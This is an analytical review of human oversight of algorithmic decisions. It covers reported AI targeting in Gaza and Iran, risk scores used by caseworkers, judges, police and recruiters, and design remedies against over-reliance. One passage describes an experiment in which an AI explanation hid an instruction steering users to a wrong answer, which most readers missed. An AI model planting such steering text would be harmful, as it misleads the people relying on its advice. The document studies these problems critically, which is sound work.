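In military targeting, people make many decisions from a distance and under short deadlines, and errors kill people. The most detailed allegations of routine approval come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers, whose account Fortune (2024) summarises, said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. At one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The army knew it was only about 90% accurate, yet officers spent seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Longreads (2024) quotes one officer who put the time at about 20 seconds and called the human role a "rubber stamp".

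At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, some 3,700 of those people were not militants. The reported check would have caught few of these errors, because it mostly didn't test for the mistakes the system was likely to make. Officers could notice that the system had marked a woman, but not that it had confused a man with a militant of the same name.

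Abraham's sources also said that the army set the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance. In the first weeks of the war, they said, it allowed 15 or 20 for each junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. With a preset limit, an officer only has to compare the estimated deaths with the limit, and does not have to judge whether killing a particular militant justifies killing the civilians near him.

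Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. The military also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it maintains that the data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions.

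Both sides agree that analysts used a computer system to help find targets and that a person approved the strikes. They disagree about how the system worked and how much the approval involved. The scores, the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the casualty limits come from the unnamed officers, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. *The Guardian* published similar details from the same interviews, so its report does not independently confirm them.

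### Maven and the Minab school

The American debate concerns the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials acknowledged using it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the war that began on 28 February 2026. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Anthropic's model Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

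War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure shows how fast the campaign moved, but it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent. It would be accurate only if one person had made all the decisions, one after another, on the day of the strikes. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each. Planners had also chosen some of the targets earlier. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to preselected lists of verified targets.

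On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility when NDTV published *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, although officials told reporters that an internal investigation had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had still not released the investigation's report by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public information about the cause therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials.

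Those officials agree that the data was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

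The role of AI is less certain. Bloomberg's sources said investigators had identified over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with the old data, a compressed timetable and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says humans kept the final decision about what to strike, and former military officials quoted by Military Times said "Humans — not AI — are to blame". Palantir says that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the error, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*.

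CNN's reporting, carried by the television station KEYT, suggests that over-reliance may not be the whole explanation. Its sources said that databases contained warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for what two sources called "expediency". If so, the commanders may have trusted the target list too much, but they also gave too little weight to warnings displayed by their own systems, which could have saved the school. Faster or more prominent warnings would not necessarily have helped, because the commanders had decided that speed mattered more.

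The military and its critics agree that humans approve the recommendations, but disagree about how much control it gives them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to War on the Rocks, software can also shape a decision before a commander sees it, by determining which options reach the screen. This resembles the drone experiment, except that the commander may not know which options the system left out.

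There is also no good public evidence that the technology has made targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the US introduced it, but a change in the intensity or location of the fighting could also explain the rise. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. A count of 13,000 targets shows how much the military did, but little about whether it was winning or whom it killed.

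At Minab, an officer who approved the school from a list, with only minutes to decide and no access to the 2019 note, would have been in Elish's moral crumple zone if the blame had stopped with that officer. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had more control, because they set the pace and could have ordered another check.

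## How judges, caseworkers and recruiters use scores

Volunteers in an experiment usually use a system for the first time, work alone and harm nobody if they choose badly. Judges and caseworkers have often handled hundreds of similar cases, and many hear from colleagues or lawyers before they decide. Field studies in courts and child-protection offices mostly find that scores change few of the decisions made there. Police officers in Spain, by contrast, leave nearly every score unchanged.

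### Child-protection meetings in Douglas County

Teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. It uses 460 pieces of information from child welfare and benefits records, but nothing from the new report.

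*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings covering 207 referrals. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the risk score. Teams with access reviewed the family's history and the new report and discussed what to do before opening the score.

If the score matched the caseworkers' view, they moved on to the next family. They found scores in the middle of the range frustrating, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they looked for reasons the tool was wrong, arguing that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it could not account for help a family was already getting. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns.

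Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases out of 207 in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16 and reconsidered how the child had got some cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues already dealing with the family, so that somebody would ask about a new allegation of sexual abuse. The count understates the score's influence, because only some of the teams could see the score. But the researchers also found no reliable link between scores and decisions across the referrals.

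Many of the caseworkers' objections were sound, since the tool did ignore the new report. But they raised them only when they disagreed with the score, although a score that ignores the new report is no more trustworthy when it matches the team's opinion. This is closer to defending a first impression than to weighing evidence. Deciding before opening the score may have encouraged this by giving each team a position to defend.

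The display caused some of the trouble with middling scores. One team took an 8 to mean the case could go either way, but children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even a score of 20 meant only 35%. The screen showed these percentages too, yet caseworkers discussed only the score. A low chance of removal is much more informative than "neutral", though it does not settle whether an allegation needs investigating.

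The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial in the county, which Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Teams with the score also had slightly shorter discussions, but the trial was too small to show whether children were safer. The pandemic disrupted the trial. The county also assigned the score by team and day, so a family without a score could get one if somebody reported the family again.

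### Trials in other child-protection agencies

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided that problem in another Colorado county by keeping each household in the group it was first assigned to. The trial followed 4,681 children from late 2020 and used statewide hospital records to measure harm. Children whose teams could see a similar 1-to-20 score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group.

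The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They were not following the score, since they investigated about the same share of families as before and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score talked more about family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the score gave teams a quick summary of a family's history and left them more attention for the current allegation. If so, a study that measured only how closely decisions matched the score would have missed the benefit.

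The result needs to be replicated before an agency relies on it. The researchers had not specified the main outcome, an index of six hospital measures, before the trial. The index improved by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost one time in 20. The meeting notes are also only an indirect record of what people were thinking.

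In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly varied whether supervisors in Northampton County had access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals. When supervisors had the score, they arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

A fourth study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found changes at the low-risk end of the scale instead. It used an accident in a large county in the western United States, where the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, teams that had the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals than teams that did not, with no clear difference for high-risk ones. The effect was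 small and faded over time. Rhema Vaithianathan leads the group that develops such tools, so she had little reason to play down their influence.

These agencies used similar scores but got different results, so it is hard to predict how a score will affect decisions in a new office. Even so, none of the four studies found caseworkers deferring completely to the score.

### Scores that a fault had made wrong

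A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to observe how people at work respond when a system is wrong. The county introduced a risk score for calls to its child-abuse hotline in August 2016. The fault made some database queries return zeros when they should have found a record, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. Most of the errors were small.

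*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to call screeners with recalculated, correct scores. Among referrals with displayed scores between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the displayed scores blindly, referrals with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation. More than half of the under-scored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners seem to have recognised real need.

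Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk referrals "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Screeners sent 66% of all labelled referrals for investigation, and a slightly lower share, 57%, of those that had the label only because of the fault. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimated risks much like accurate ones. Screeners may have been more willing to correct an error that could leave a child in danger than one that could cause a needless visit.

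The screeners could still open the original records, which contained the missing information, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, but they could not test either explanation. Their findings cover an early period with experienced staff. Newcomers who have always had a score may check the records less often.

### Judges

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The tool scores the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial there in which court staff gave the judge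 a printout only in even-numbered cases. It was the first randomised trial of such a tool in a working criminal court.

The first results covered 1,891 cases and showed little overall effect. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later compared each decision with the recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw:

| | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
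|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail given | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the tool's recommendations raised the judge's rate of agreement with them by 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. The judge would have agreed with most of them anyway, so a court that recorded only the 75.5% might overestimate how much the judge depended on the tool. The few decisions that changed went in both directions, so the share of signature bonds hardly moved.

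Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the court would have made more mistakes if it had always followed the tool, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. So the judge in this court was mostly right not to defer. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated a single judge, and another judge might have gained more from the tool or followed it more often.

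In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this trial and other research on courts. They concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them and show no sign of over-relying on them. They cite an earlier analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small falls in incarceration but rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

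A small average effect is weaker evidence against over-reliance than it seems, because opposite effects can cancel out, as they did in the sentencing experiment that compared a poorer defendant with a more affluent one. Kentucky's bail recommendations did change decisions noticeably, but a new law backed them.

The longest record comes from Virginia, which in 2003 introduced a sentencing tool to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over the years. If judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves, we would have expected its influence to grow. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. The estimate assumes that people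 in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score who were released.

Virginia's judges were especially likely to be lenient with young defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* notes that young people reoffend more, so following the tool would have lengthened their sentences. Many judges presumably saw youth as a reason for mercy as well as a sign of risk. The lay participants in Green and Chen's experiment gave risk more weight when they were shown a score, but the Virginia judges, who had long-standing views about punishment, seem to have kept weighing a defendant's youth against the risk.

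Judges may also ignore a tool because it gives them little information. *Ghosting the Machine* describes how Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, after years of public criticism, removed the score and the chart of risk levels from its tool. Judges now see a text box that reads "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. The box is meant to prompt a fuller report on the defendant, but some counties already order such reports routinely and others seldom do. Poor communication with judges made matters worse. The judges' neglect of this tool is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a clear, prominent number.

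### Police officers and VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess whether a man will attack his current or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer records whether each of 35 warning signs is present. The system then assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, and each level comes with a set amount of police protection.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that police officers keep the risk level that VioGén assigns in 95% of cases, and concludes that they are delegating their judgement to the system. Eticas, which audits algorithms, did not measure this rate itself because the government had refused it access to the data, so it took the figure from a 2014 study. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* uses the same source. The Star's *An algorithm told police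 she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Spanish officials still put the rate at about 95%, but no independent audit seems to have checked it. The figure also predates the new protocol and new version of the system that took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

The 95% does not by itself show automation bias. Under the rules Eticas describes, officers could raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it alone. Officers also supplied the answers that produced the level, so it already reflected some of their own judgement. As in Dane County, the missing figure is how often officers would have chosen the same level without the system. The police could find out by having officers in a sample of cases record their own assessment before seeing the system's.

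The deaths are a stronger reason for concern. The Star reports that a judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and that 55 of the victims (56%) had received negligible or low scores. In 2021, about 87% of all active cases were at these two levels. The comparison is rough because the killings span many years, but the women who died were less likely than others to have had one of these scores, so the score did contain some information. But most of the victims were at the levels that bring the least protection. Human review exists to catch such cases, and officers could raise the level. The figures do not show how often an officer had heard something that should have led them to do so.

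### Recruiters and lenders

Experiments on hiring and lending have found much more deference than the studies of courts. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Fair advice made their choices less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In later discussions, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

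In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

The 90% figure probably overstates how often people would follow bad advice against good evidence. The researchers made the candidates similarly qualified, so participants could follow the AI's suggestion without passing over a better applicant. But this is common in recruitment, where a shortlist often contains several people who could do the job.

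Neither experiment involved a real vacancy or loan, and the second used online participants, who would not have to work with the person they chose. The first still shows that professional experience is not enough to protect people from biased advice.

### Why the settings differ

| Setting | What people knew that the system did not | Obstacle to overriding | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County teams | The new report | No formal one | Changed two decisions because of high scores |
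| Allegheny County screeners | The call and the correct records | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Investigated 66% of "mandatory" referrals |
| Dane County judge | Police affidavit and lawyers' statements | None | Matched 75.5% of recommendations, against 69.9% unseen |
| Spanish police | The woman's full account | Could raise the level but not lower it | Kept about 95% of levels |
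| University of Washington participants | Little beyond the résumés | None | Chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time |

The studies in the table suggest that people rely less on a system when they have important information that it lacks. This explanation is plausible and fits Grimon and Mills's finding that the score helped most with complicated referrals. But the trials varied who saw a score, not how much else people knew, so no experiment in the table tests it. The Spanish case also seems to count against it, because officers heard the woman's account and still kept nearly every risk level the system assigned.

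Extra information does not guarantee a better decision either. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment could see a patient's history, which the AI could not, but on average they gained nothing from the AI's predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were more likely to detain defendants accused of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm often detained people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

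*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared less experienced call screeners at one child-abuse hotline with senior screeners who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The less experienced screeners' decisions were closer to the score. This matches the pattern among the pathologists, but both findings are correlations. Newer screeners may have followed the score, or learned to look for the same things it measures. The senior screeners also investigated far more families overall, so their distance from the score does not show that they chose better.

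The evidence on workload comes mostly from laboratories, where a countdown made pathologists rely on AI more. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied on VioGén more when the pandemic increased their work, but says it has no data on how workload affects the women concerned. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. That time may explain their independence, but so may working in groups, deciding before they saw the score, or using a tool that left out the new report.

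In experiments, feedback changes how much people rely on a tool, but a team of caseworkers that closes a report may never learn what happened to the child. None of the field trials varied how much staff learned about outcomes. The effects in Virginia and in the western county may have faded because people gradually learned the tools' weaknesses, or only because the novelty wore off.

Sanctions for overriding are the best-supported difference, and the strongest evidence for them comes from the bail decisions of judges facing re-election. In Allegheny County, the share of referrals qualifying for the "mandatory" label that were investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. The approval rule probably contributed, but we cannot tell how much because the score and the label were introduced at the same time. Even an informal threat can matter, as when one Douglas County team worried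 that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score".

### Overrides and prejudice

People who depart from a score may be correcting its mistakes or acting on their own prejudices. Virginia's judges did both, sparing some young people longer sentences but also giving Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. In Kentucky, judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

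Overrides can also reduce a disparity. *Ghosting the Machine* cites research in which screeners at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania considered each family's wider circumstances and so narrowed the gap between Black and white children that the algorithm alone would have produced. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score itself seemed to reduce the disparity. Teams without it investigated Black children much more often than other children, and teams with it investigated fewer of the Black children whose scores were low. This finding is tentative because only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

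An office can reduce its total errors through overrides and still treat one group worse than another. The benefits system wrongly flags 294 claimants with steady earnings and 196 with irregular earnings. If officials clear 80% of the first group, whose payslips are easy to read, but only 50% of the second, the number of wrongly suspended payments falls from 490 to about 157. Honest claimants with irregular earnings were already six times as likely as those with steady earnings to be wrongly flagged. After the overrides, they are 15 times as likely to lose their payments.

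## Changing the display and the review procedure

The benefits office could try to prevent wrongly suspended payments by changing what its officials see, or the order in which they see it. Researchers have mostly tested three remedies: warning people about errors, explaining the system's advice, and making people decide before they see the advice. Each has reduced over-reliance in some experiments and failed in others.

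### Warnings

The simplest remedy is a sentence telling people that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such messages in three experiments. Participants imagined they were doctors and judged whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample was a mixture of dark and light cells, and the answer depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for the first 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

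The first experiment had 175 students in three groups. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the error rate was 13% among students who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, 20% among those who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who had read neither. The only reliable difference was between the first and third groups, in the second half of the assisted samples. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", although Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the errors.

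The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong:

| | Warned | Not warned | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, with the AI | About 17% | About 30% | – |
| Third experiment, with the AI | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Third experiment, after the AI was off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

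The warning worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. After it was turned off, the unwarned group made reliably more errors than people who had never used it, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

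The warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice, but this task could hardly have shown it if they had. People without the AI got most of the other samples right, so anyone who ignored correct advice would usually still have answered correctly. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, telling people that an AI was overconfident led them to reject good advice as well as bad.

In the first experiment, students who were not warned estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They still followed it, perhaps because they did not know which cases it got wrong. In the benefits office, the warning "Only one in 12 flags on people with irregular earnings is right" would give an official a reason to read those people's files more closely, which "AI can make mistakes" does not. Vicente and Matute did not test warnings this specific.

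### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help people spot bad advice by showing the reasons for it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested this with 16 hospital staff, most of whom planned shifts as part of their job. An AI suggested six changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Participants used two versions of the screen, one with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one without reasons. They wore eye-tracking glasses.

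With reasons on the screen, the median share of looking time that participants gave to the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share they gave to the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted almost the same number of suggestions (4.50 out of six with reasons and 4.44 without) and felt no more confident.

Extra text takes time to read, so some of this shift was unavoidable. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons made it less necessary to check the plan by eye. People may also simply have checked less. We can't tell which from the acceptance figures, because they don't show whether the accepted suggestions were good. An official who reads "income changed three times" beside a flag might likewise spend less time on the payslips that would show the changes were ordinary.

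The same staff saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain. Many could not pick out the most or least certain days, although a button opened an explanation of the band. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale.

Many people do not read an AI's explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who received it missed it. But this was an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds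 on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help.

Explanations may help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. For a flagged claim, a link to the payslip that does not match the declared income would meet this condition. A list of the factors that raised the score probably would not, because the official would still have to investigate each one.

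An explanation can also make a system seem more trustworthy than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI designed to be wrong half the time. Over 12 cars, participants followed the advice from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Those who found the AI more transparent switched more often in both directions. The researchers randomised who saw explanations but not who found the AI transparent, so this link may arise because people who already trusted the AI were more likely to call it transparent and to follow its advice. Seeing explanations was only weakly linked to switching to wrong answers, and that link could be due to chance.

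### Explaining the system's bias

Some explanations describe how unfair a system is instead of why it made a recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles were adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group the bias hurt, and which facts about a candidate contributed to it. The recommendations were right only half the time, and the charts were randomly generated.

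Adding the chart reduced agreement with the AI from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy stayed near 60%. Participants' ratings of the screen's ease of use fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

Daish and colleagues report that the decisions became fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 when they saw recommendations and 11.1 when they also saw the chart.

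However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who judges four candidates from each group and gets one more right in one group than in the other has a gap of 25 points. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is close to the reported pattern. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but those unequal numbers may still explain much of the improvement.

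### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors use checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted them to AI advice. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they made a decision before seeing the advice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

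| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without an AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so participants must have done worse when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. The table combines the three designs, which did not differ reliably, so it does not isolate the effect of deciding first.

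People often dislike these designs. Participants rated them more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but were about equally willing to use either. The more participants liked and trusted their system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so staff complaints are not good evidence that a forcing step has failed. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

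Other tests of these designs had mixed results. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which deciding first improved performance and another in which it made people less likely to agree with the AI, which helps only if the AI is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

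People who decide first can also end up defending their answer, as the child-protection teams in Douglas County may have done. This would do less harm in the benefits office, where most flags are wrong, than in an office where most are right.

Officials at the benefits office review only flagged claims, so they know the system's recommendation before they open the file. The dashboard could hide the risk score and the expected gain until the official has written down a decision, but the office could hide the flag itself only by mixing in some unflagged claims. Even one extra minute per flag would add about 11 hours of work a week, and the two officials have 70 hours for the week's 670 flags.

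### One format for everything

These remedies help people judge whether a recommendation is correct. They do little to help people weigh a moral consideration that the dashboard omits or mentions only in words, such as a claimant's right to answer an accusation. In Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment, the distortion came from mixing numbers and words, which suggests presenting every attribute in the same format, though the office must then choose which of the two to use.

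A numerical dashboard might show an 87% risk of fraud, an expected gain of €1,143 and a "fair treatment" score of 40 out of 100. Someone has to decide what counts as a 40, and once it is on the screen, the low score looks like a weakness that a large enough gain could make up for.

A dashboard that used words instead of numbers might show "fraud likely", "good saving" and "claimant not yet heard". This avoids putting a number on the claimant's right to be heard, but it discards information the official needs. If the office wants to suspend payments only when the chance of fraud is above 80%, a label that covers 65% to 90% is of little use.

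The dilemma is hardest to avoid for matters of degree that have no natural unit, such as hardship or humiliation. For these, the office has to accept either some imbalance between numbers and words or some false precision. The dilemma does not arise for yes-or-no facts, such as whether a claimant has had a hearing, because words can state them fully. Nor does it arise for considerations that are already numerical, such as how many weeks a household has gone without money.

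A common format is also suitable only when the attributes belong in the same comparison. This is the case when someone is choosing between hotels, but a right to a hearing shouldn't be weighed against other attributes, so the office can deal with it before comparing the rest.

### A rights check before the total

One proposal is to give officials a first screen without a risk score or a sum of money. On it, they would record whether the office has told the claimant what it suspects, whether the claimant has had two weeks to answer, and whether an official has read any answer. Until all three conditions are met, the only buttons would be "contact the claimant" and "keep paying". The risk score and expected gain would appear on a second screen.

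The argument for this design is indirect. A total that the official has not yet seen cannot distract them from a missing letter, and the software does not let them skip the hearing for the sake of a gain, however large. The order of the screens protects fair treatment in a way that a "fair treatment" score could not.

The check has drawbacks. If contacting a claimant takes ten minutes, contacting all 670 would take about 112 hours, more than the two officials have for the entire review. The office would also keep paying fraudulent claimants for at least two more weeks. Without more staff, officials would be under pressure to confirm steps that nobody had done properly. Software could check the facts that need no judgement, such as the date of the letter, and leave officials to assess the reply. Officials who have completed the check might also treat it as permission to suspend, and think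 less about the claimant's circumstances on the second screen.

### Showing who bears the errors

Another proposal is to break the €766,000 total down by the people whom the flags affect. With the same saving of €5,000 per fraud and cost of €200 per investigation, the office's figures would be:

| | Steady earnings | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 456 | 214 |
| Frauds found | 162 | 18 |
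| Honest claimants flagged | 294 | 196 |
| Honest claimants flagged per fraud found | 1.8 | 10.9 |
| Net gain | €718,800 | €47,200 |

People with irregular earnings are 40% of the honest claimants whom the system flags, but their flags produce only 6% of the net gain. If a stopped payment does more than about €241 of harm to each honest household in this group, flagging the group does more harm than good. For people with steady earnings, the threshold is about €2,445. A manager therefore has good reason to wait for a review before suspending payments to people with irregular earnings.

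An official reviewing one file needs a short statement, such as "about 1 in 12 flags like this one is right". Clinicians refused to discharge patients about twice as often when they read a risk as a frequency rather than a percentage. The display should therefore describe wrongly flagged honest households and missed frauds in the same format, so that neither error seems more vivid than the other.

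A breakdown is also easy to misread. Participants in the parole study had watched a video about the bias chart, yet they were right only 60% of the time about which group, if any, the bias hurt. A small table of counts may be clearer, but it could still lead officials to dismiss every flag on irregular earnings without reading the file.

### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an AI agent weakens the attention and skill it requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails.

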